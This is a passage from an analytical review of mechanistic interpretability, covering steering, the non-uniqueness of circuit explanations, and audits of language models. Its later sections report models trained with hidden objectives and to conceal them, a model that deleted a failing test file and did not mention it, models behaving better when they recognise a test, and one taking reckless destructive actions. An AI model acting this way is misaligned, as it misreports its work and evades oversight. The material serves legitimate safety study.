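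Steering can also make a model worse at its task. When Cai and colleagues used a probe's direction to shorten the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B by 23%, its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened the reasoning more and lowered accuracy by only about three points. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a commercial steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompting changed the models' behaviour modestly but preserved their accuracy on exam questions, which made it the better choice overall.

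These comparisons show that people can often control a network without explaining it. But they are weaker evidence against the argument from control than they seem, because that argument is strongest for preventing behaviour, and most of the tasks involve getting the model to do something easy, such as mentioning a bridge. Prompts are poor at preventing behaviour because users can often talk a model out of its instructions. Wu and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 study in which Adam Karvonen and others used sparse autoencoders to stop models from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in their code. None of the alternatives offered a better trade-off between stopping the behaviour and keeping the model's other abilities.

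### Does control improve as the explanation does?

A few studies vary the quality of an explanation and measure how control changes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. To score how interpretable each one was, they had a language model describe its features and then use the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. They measured steering much as *AxBench* does. The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was about 0.30, so if we picked two autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would steer better roughly 65% of the time.

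That modest link between interpretability and steering disappeared among the features that were best for steering. The researchers selected these features with a quick test of how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. The test improved steering scores by about half compared with the best earlier selection rule, and was more useful for choosing features than a good description of what each one represents.

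Jørgensen and Hansen's steering improvement is only limited evidence that better labels give more control, because their procedure both improved the labels and chose which features to use. When they put the old labels back on the chosen features, these still steered better than random ones, so at least part of the gain came from finding features with strong effects.

In both studies, the explanations differed in how well they described single features, not in how much of the mechanism they included. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of including more of the mechanism. It searched for the components behind a model's preference for one programming language's syntax over another's, with a budget of either 12 or 40 components. At the larger budget, 6 of 15 circuits were specific to the preference, compared with 1 of 15 at the smaller. Copying activations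 into a circuit reversed the preference in only two runs, one at each budget. Two successes are too few to show a trend, and a larger circuit may still omit an important backup mechanism.

A partial explanation can also give nearly all the control needed for a particular purpose. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced how the effect of one steering vector spread through a model. About 4% of the candidate connections carried 93% of the effect, and cutting them blocked it completely. Someone who only wanted to block that intervention would not need a fuller explanation. The paper does not claim that these connections are the unique circuit for the behaviour when nobody is steering the model.

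None of these studies varied completeness while holding everything else fixed, but such an experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take a circuit like the one for indirect object identification, give one group of people a version without the backup heads and another group the full version, and ask both to stop the model from choosing the right name. Comparing their results would show how much, if at all, including the backup heads helps.

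### Complete understanding or useful understanding?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this record. Barez and colleagues distinguish several research orientations, including *ambitious* interpretability, in which researchers seek complete mechanistic understanding, and *pragmatic* interpretability, in which they measure progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, publicly took the pragmatic position in late 2025. The team accepts partial understanding if it helps with a measurable task on a real model.

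The comparisons above give this position a good deal of support. For years researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations and how readable their features looked, but neither measure guaranteed that the features would be useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A team that tests its methods on a task, with prompting and probes as baselines, finds out much sooner whether those methods are useful.

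Leo Gao, a researcher who defends the ambitious position, wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He is betting that deeper understanding will still hold when the model changes, while shallower methods may not. Guo and colleagues' results give this some support, since the edits that survived new prompts and retraining were based on a better account of the mechanism. A team that judges methods by one task could easily have missed the difference, because an edit that only hides a fact can do well on the original prompt.

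Much of the disagreement is about how the benefits of understanding grow. If each additional factor in an explanation brings a little more control, pragmatic researchers can stop when the gains no longer justify the effort. But if the main benefits arrive only when an explanation is nearly complete, because a single missed route is enough to make an intervention fail, then we should expect weak results from partial explanations, and those results don't count against the ambitious project. No current study can rule this out, since nobody has a nearly complete explanation of a large model's behaviour to test. That lack should also worry ambitious researchers. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers who applied attribution graphs to one of Anthropic's models gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even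 the successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

For now, the pragmatic approach seems better for most practical work, and the ambitious approach matters most for problems where missing a single route would be dangerous.

### Is the mechanistic project misguided?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject more than the ambitious version. Their May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers argues that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a mind, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that no simple mechanism explains. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

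They also argue that any explanation short enough to grasp must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, and people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

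This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model at once. It has less force against explaining one behaviour, because the contrast can make most of the model irrelevant. For example, the account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names fits in a paragraph. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases still holds, since even that circuit matches the model poorly on many individual sentences. Their point also supports the completeness norm, because they agree that an explanation has to cover the exceptions before anyone can rely on it for safety, though they doubt that people can produce one.

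They also call the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include a DeepMind project that spent months on one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The project found a group of components that seemed responsible for the task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is a fair example of an explanation whose gaps limited its use, but some of the others are less fair. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, are not meant to describe a mechanism, and Barez and colleagues class them separately from mechanistic methods. The "roughly nonexistent" verdict also doesn't account for Guo and colleagues' edits, published the year before, though those were laboratory results, not a tool in everyday use.

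Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach called *representation engineering*, which identifies meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. As a general method of control, it has not clearly done better than the approach they criticise. Two of the original representation engineering techniques scored 0.127 and 0.105 in *AxBench*, slightly below sparse autoencoders. When Cai and colleagues tested methods for judging whether an agent's next action was safe, one of the two techniques did best on two of the three models, but it beat prompting by only one or two percentage points.

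## Is there a single complete explanation to find?

Anyone who tries to complete an explanation assumes that there is only one to complete. In statistics, the corresponding property of a model is *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if enough data would determine the values of its parameters. The model y = a × b × x, where a and b are unknown, is not identifiable. We could learn from measurements of x and y that a × b is 6, but however many we took, we could not learn whether a is 2 and b is 3, or a is 1 and b is 6.

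Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to mechanistic interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria for a fixed behaviour. They counted two explanations as rivals only if both had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but disagreed about which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs. This excludes harmless differences, such as one explanation describing layers and another describing neurons.

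### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

To check every candidate, Méloux and colleagues needed very small networks. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations using two strategies that researchers also apply to large models:

- **Where-then-what** starts with the location. They tried every possible circuit, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activations.
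- **What-then-where** starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons whose states correspond to its steps. To test a match, researchers change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree.

They found 85 perfect circuits when they started with the location, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations. When they started with an algorithm instead, they tested only two ways of computing XOR, which amount to "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both passed every intervention, and they could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways.

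In other networks, trained on various logic gates, the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size. Among networks with any valid explanation, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one valid explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

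Some of this variety comes from the criteria. A circuit counted as perfect if it could do the task alone, so circuits that left out a backup could pass, even though they would fail the test of circuit completeness.

Limiting the interpretations to logic gates creates more competing explanations. Imagine a neuron that adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings are consistent with its activations, but neither describes the neuron as fully as saying that it adds its inputs, which an interpretation limited to logic gates can't say.

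Neither point removes the problem. Two different algorithms passed the test of matching interventions, which is stricter than reproducing the behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

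### How the test helps to define the circuit

Even when researchers know exactly how a network works, they may disagree about its circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with tiny transformers compiled from written programs instead of trained. One program reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are "x". For this, an attention head needs each character's position, which it receives through a connection from the input.

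Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. If we replace its signal with the signal from another text, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems irrelevant. If we set the signal to zero, the head loses the positions and the program fails, so the connection seems essential. Earlier researchers ran automatic search methods with the first kind of ablation, compared the results with a "correct" circuit based on the second, and concluded that the methods made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

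Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once researchers specify the ablation and the measure of success. They compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a method that differed from all the others in at least one respect. Even seemingly minor differences can matter. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness score substantially, and so did averaging the percentages for individual sentences instead of calculating one percentage from the averages.

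Philosophers would recognise this as a choice of contrast. One ablation tests what the program needs to work at all, and the other tests what makes its answer differ between texts. The two circuits are compatible because they are answers to different questions, but a reader who sees only the circuits could easily mistake them for competing explanations.

### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

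In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices would matter if a company had to file an explanation with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and circuits are an obvious source for the part about how a system works. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

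He studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices that an analyst has to make. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan before running the main experiment. The combinations gave 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the registered threshold.

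A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly occupied (early, middle or late) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the *flip rate*, the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six attribute the behaviour to early layers, three to late layers and one to middle layers. There are 45 pairs of analysts:

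pairs that agree = 15 + 3 + 0 = 18

flip rate = (45 − 18) ÷ 45 = 60%

He also proposed calling the most common statement *filable* if the share of analysts who give it is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. In the example that share is 60%, so the statement fails at a tolerance of 20%. It would pass if eight of the ten analysts said early layers and two said late, but 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts would still disagree, a flip rate of 36%. So a second analyst can have a fair chance of contradicting a filable statement.

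In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit mostly in early layers, had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% required by the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. The next most common, with 28.5%, was a sparse circuit mostly in late layers. Making every analyst agree on one of the seven choices did not help much:

| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate if all analysts choose alike |
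|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered sentences used for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The circuits overlapped very little. For the median pair, shared connections made up 4% of all the connections in either circuit. This low figure largely reflects differences in size, so it is not strong evidence of completely different mechanisms. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lay wholly inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of only 0.1%. From the sizes Mahale reports, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, and the overlap in such a pair cannot exceed 4%.

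Size also affects how to read the two most common statements. They may describe parts of the same circuit, although Mahale says that they contradict each other and a regulator who received both would have to agree. The known circuit for this task runs from early layers, where heads detect the repeated name, to late layers, where heads copy the answer, so a small circuit in the late layers could be the last step of a large one mostly in the early layers.

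When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That average combines two very different groups. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, presumably because circuits that large spread across much of the model. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, 34–58% of equal-size pairs still disagreed, even with size left in the statement.

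The discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. Without the size control, the random circuits looked more stable, and Mahale rightly warns against that comparison.

Other limits are harder to correct for. The threshold rejected 52.3% of the specifications, very unevenly across measures of success. It kept nearly every circuit scored by how much the model loses without it, but only 22% of those scored by whether the circuit is sufficient. As a result, one measure supplied 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%. The shares also describe only this grid of options. They don't estimate how often real analysts would disagree, because analysts might well avoid some of the combinations.

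Mahale also wrote the program that turns circuits into statements. Other ways of dividing circuits by size gave flip rates of 70–77%, and dropping size from the statement gave 57%, so the result does not depend on one set of cut-offs. A different kind of statement, such as one about what the heads do, might be more or less stable. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on another small model but had not yet run it.

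One weakness of the filability rule is that the company declares which choices are defensible. Mahale requires a citation for each option, but a company could still raise the largest share by listing few options. Regulators would have to check the list. They would also have to choose the tolerance, which is a value judgement.

### Could different circuits carry out one computation?

Finding many different circuits would matter less if they were all versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Mahale, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the input statistics while keeping the task fixed, and found that structurally different circuits implemented the same computation. They called this *phantom specialisation*. If the same is true of Mahale's circuits, his flip rate mostly reflects which of several equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find.

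Mahale reports that his circuits did not behave alike. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of sentences, but much of that agreement could be chance. If two circuits each got 70% of the sentences right and their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, for 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

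This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it does not show that they contain different mechanisms. The smallest circuits, with ten connections, make up a third of the pool, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, close to guessing between two names. We can learn little about how the model does the task from circuits that barely do it. Where accuracy reached 95%, circuits agreed on about 92% of sentences, and kappa depends on the few that one of them got wrong.

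Kappa also compares the circuits' answers, while the objection is about the computation that produces them. Two circuits could each contain most of the same mechanism but fail on different sentences because they lack different parts of it. To tell whether the circuits share a mechanism, researchers would have to intervene on corresponding steps in both and see whether the effects match.

The location of a computation can matter even when the computation is the same. An account of the roles in GPT-2 small would be the same whether it named the name movers or their backups. That account may be enough to understand the procedure, but anyone who wants to disable the procedure needs to know about both the name movers and their backups.

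### Two published accounts of one behaviour

Researchers also arrive at rival explanations without looking for them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same small networks. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and performing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The networks were given two rearrangements and learned to name the equivalent one.

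Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices to find the answer. They could extract the matrices from the activations. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that neurons sort the rearrangements into sets, such as all those that send object 2 to place 4. In their account, if the result lies outside a neuron's set, the neuron raises the scores of the answers outside that set. They described this account as a complete reverse engineering of the network, and noted that the earlier team had claimed to find a different algorithm.

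*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the two sides of the dispute had each seen part of a larger pattern. Both teams had described the neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron shuffles its corners, and both earlier observations follow from this. The new account also explains why networks prefer one type of matrix to another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The preferred type needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

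Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using them to prove lower bounds on accuracy, the method that Gross and colleagues introduced. The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. An account based on the sets of rearrangements gave no guarantee for any of them. The new account also failed for about half the networks, many of which turned out to depart from the structure it describes. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

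Interventions had not revealed the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the set-based explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So experiments that seem to confirm an explanation may not distinguish it from competing ones.

Lan and colleagues present the case as a warning, because a decision-maker in 2023 had no good way to tell which account to trust. The case is also encouraging, because a more complete explanation eventually settled the disagreement. But both earlier studies had passed peer review, and one had already called its explanation complete.

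### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many locations in the scan that some were bound to look active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and others, argues that interpretability has similar problems and should treat explanations as estimates, with error bars and alternative explanations.

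One remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. In the paper, researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to detect whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The original probes had presumably found information already in the words, so their success did not show that training had taught the model to compute sentiment.

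Comparing a trained network with random ones cannot help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of this problem. One is *underspecification*, where many predictive models fit the same data, as often happens with probes. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. The remedy is to run further interventions on the network.

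The paper's example of overdetermination is much like the earlier toy model with heads A and B. Both parts copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Preferring the smallest faithful circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Interventions can, as we see when the input is 0:

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
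| Whole model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit of A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit of B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the model in every column. Here, looking for a unique explanation and looking for a complete one both lead to that circuit, but preferring a simpler explanation leads to an incomplete one.

More generally, if at least one explanation fits perfectly, testing more interventions may rule out some of the perfect fits but cannot add new ones. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper therefore recommends that researchers who cannot separate them report the whole set. In the example, researchers who had only the model's ordinary outputs should report that either part may be enough.

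### Does this defeat completeness, or only uniqueness?

Once the contrast, the kind of part and the range of conditions are fixed, whether a part makes a difference is a matter of fact. Two different lists of parts therefore cannot both contain all and only the relevant ones. If both lists pass a test, the test is weaker than the norm of completeness. Most of the rival circuits passed a weaker test of this kind, which only required them to reproduce a behaviour.

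So the existence of many valid explanations does not refute the norm and may even support it. In the model with parts A and B, the circuits of A and of B predict the ordinary output equally well, but neither shows that stopping that output requires disabling both parts. This counts against the reply, which Méloux and colleagues suggest a pragmatist might give, that several explanations are no problem if each is useful for prediction or control.

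A network could still have more than one complete explanation, in two ways. An explanation in terms of attention heads and one in terms of features might both be complete, each in its own terms. A complete list of parts also leaves room for different descriptions of what the parts do. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two descriptions of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, someone who only wanted to control the network would have no reason to choose between them. If their predictions differed for even one intervention, carrying it out would show that at least one description was wrong.

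There is therefore no strictly unique explanation to find, but an explanation can still be complete relative to a particular question and set of terms. Passing the usual tests is weak evidence that a circuit is missing nothing, because thousands of other circuits may have passed too. If two analysts ask the same question in the same terms and get conflicting answers, an auditor can infer that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. The auditor can conclude much less from agreement, especially if both analysts used the same software, because they may have missed the same backup component.

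## Which audit questions need a complete explanation?

How much a missed component matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A presence claim needs only one mechanism that the auditor has shown to affect what the model does, and missing a second one elsewhere doesn't make the claim false. An absence claim covers the whole model, so one missed mechanism makes it false, however well the auditor understands the rest.

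### Finding a hidden advertisement

A controlled test in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows how little explanation a presence claim needs. Researchers gave a Mistral model and a Qwen model three hidden objectives each by training small additions to their weights. One objective was to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand, and another was to argue for the ancient theory of epicycles, in which planets move in circles upon circles.

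The researchers started from features shared by reference models that lacked these objectives. They subtracted the part of the altered model's activations that those features could account for, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. Then they looked for features that were more active when the model pursued its hidden objective than in control transcripts. For the dessert objective, the text that activated these features most strongly included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

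Up to this point the evidence was correlational, since a feature might respond to dessert advertising without causing it. But suppressing the features lowered the average score for expressing the planted objectives from 1.000 to 0.000 across both models and all three objectives. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so the features seem to matter while the model is writing its answer.

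This is good evidence that the model contains a mechanism for promoting the dessert, although nobody explained what determines when the model mentions it. An auditor would still want to check that the model writes sensibly with the features suppressed, because enough damage of any kind would stop the advertising. The search was also easier than a real one, since the researchers already had transcripts in which the objective was visible. The result is therefore less impressive as a test of the search method, but the claim about what they found is no weaker.

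### Failing to find a feature

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one task it describes, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file. It then reported that all five target tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

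Anthropic examined the model's activations with an *activation verbalizer*, which summarises them in ordinary language, and a sparse autoencoder. One of the verbalizer's summaries described a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", and its summaries mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The autoencoder had a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

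An auditor who used only the autoencoder might have reported that the model was not thinking about being graded. If the verbalizer was right, that report would have been false, even if every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary was labeled correctly. The verbalizer could also be wrong, but the dictionary is incomplete, so failing to find a feature for being graded is weak evidence against the verbalizer's finding. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

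According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), sparse autoencoders may omit important features that are entangled with others, and different training runs can produce different sets of features.

We can calculate how much an unsuccessful search should reassure an auditor. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Her method would find the objective half the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, then

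chance that the objective is there = (0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = about 5%

If the method would find the objective 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So to claim that a mechanism is absent, an auditor has to know how often the method detects mechanisms of that type.

### What an absence claim has to cover

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same results as a model without one. The paper calls an assurance *fragile* if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the inference that people draw from it.

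Seth and Sankarapu's argument shows that these claims need more than behavioural evidence, but it doesn't establish that internal evidence would be enough. They propose three kinds of internal evidence: probes, activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) and comparisons of a model before and after training. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That detection rate is high, but it covers only the deception in those experiments. An auditor who wants to rule out deception in general also has to consider kinds the probes were not trained or tested on. Seth and Sankarapu accept that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence on its own.

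Auditors can make an absence claim more manageable by narrowing it. Comparing a model before and after further training supports a claim about what the training added, and the auditor can ignore whatever did not change. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a forum post, proposes limiting claims to a defined set of inputs, then searching that set for cases where the behaviour occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the behaviour. Either kind of case would show that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

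Even a broad absence claim does not require an explanation of everything. Suppose a bank says that its credit model does not use the field for an applicant's age. The claim is true if every weight attached to that field is zero, and checking this does not require knowing how the model uses income. But the claim is narrow, since the model could still infer age from the length of someone's credit history. As with preventing a behaviour, an audit needs a complete list of the places and routes, but not a complete account of each one.

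An absence claim also has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, gives some reason for optimism. Features learned only from text also responded to images of the same concepts, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. The paper calls these observations very preliminary and warns against inferring much about safety from them. They also don't cover features that the researchers missed, which are the ones that could make an absence claim false.

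### Searching for planted objectives

One way to estimate a detection rate is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score a model's outputs during training, and they make errors that the model can exploit. The researchers trained the model on descriptions of these errors, and trained it to exploit some of them and not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited errors that it had encountered only in the descriptions.

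Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts.

The successful teams could both look inside the model and read its training data, and reading training data is not interpretability. The game therefore shows that greater access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu nonetheless treat the result as support for interpretability. The teams also didn't need a complete explanation, because they could identify the model's objective without tracing a circuit that made the model pursue it.

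In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

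With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. It had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that did use internals helped most on one of the easier groups of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly less successful.

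Interpretability provided useful leads in some cases. For one version of a hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to question the model on those subjects. Two of the tools that only used prompts succeeded in 15 runs each. In another case, the autoencoder identified features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator did not work out what they meant.

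These results are more informative about presence claims than absence claims. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If an auditor's method did no better than that, an unsuccessful search would lower a 10% probability of a hidden behaviour only to about 8%, even assuming no false alarms. A stronger investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

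### What developers have reported in system cards

Anthropic has also used interpretability to examine its models before releasing them. These examinations are evaluations rather than audits under Diakopoulos's definition, because the company was checking its own products.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Some features related to fake or suspicious situations had become more active during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. When the researchers suppressed such features, misbehaviour became more common. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but with one feature suppressed it used the data while stating that this violated the policy.

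Anthropic took this to show that recognising a test influenced some of the model's good behaviour. That finding holds as a presence claim, even though the explanation behind it was very incomplete. Across 1,000 responses by an earlier version of the model, the features accounted for only a "small but nonzero" share of the variation in misbehaviour, and Anthropic said it did not understand the underlying mechanism.

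The same card reports a reassuring result that needs a more complete explanation to support it. The model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, whichever way the researchers suppressed the features. This is reassuring about its behaviour outside tests only if the suppression removed most of its ability to recognise a test. If other features also help it recognise tests, it could behave worse in real use than the experiment suggests.

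For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the activation verbalizer to estimate how often the model recognised tests without saying so. It found no sign of recognition, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of the model's turns in automated audits, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and recognition in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. In about 2,700 turns of internal use, it found unspoken recognition in only seven. Thousands of these results are claims that recognition was absent from a single turn, and they depend on a tool whose judgements correlated only weakly with those of a probe for test recognition. The audit results are therefore better evidence that the model sometimes recognises tests than that it usually does not.

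Suppressing the relevant directions in an earlier version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. It had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Here too, the experiment supports a causal claim but does not explain how recognising a test changes the model's decision.

Other cards from 2026 use interpretability in similar ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware of transgressing when it does. This is a presence claim about what the model represents, and it doesn't explain why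 the model acts despite that awareness.

### Explaining one decision and certifying a repair

Many audit questions fall between these two extremes. An auditor may need to explain one decision or certify that a developer has fixed a fault.

| Claim | What the explanation must include | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains this mechanism | Evidence that the mechanism affects behaviour | Every other mechanism |
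| These factors decided this case | Every factor that would have changed this outcome | How the model treats different cases |
| The repair removed this behaviour | Every route to the behaviour on the stated inputs | Unrelated behaviour, unless the repair affects it |
| The model contains no mechanism of this kind | Every place where one could be | How the parts that have been ruled out work |

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda (Barez, 2026), uses a medical example to show what explaining one decision involves. A model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient, and the doctor wants to know why. Researchers find a component that is active for this patient and seems to respond to age, but it might instead respond to medical risk in general. They can check by testing it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.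 The distinction matters because removing the component to correct an age bias might also remove a legitimate assessment of risk.

The explanation only has to account for the choice between recommending surgery and advising against it for this patient, so it can ignore nearly everything else the model does. But even a question about a single decision can require the auditor to show that something had no influence. If the patient asks whether hair colour affected the recommendation and the answer is no, the auditor has to rule out every route from hair colour to this output, which is a much smaller task than searching the whole model for bias.

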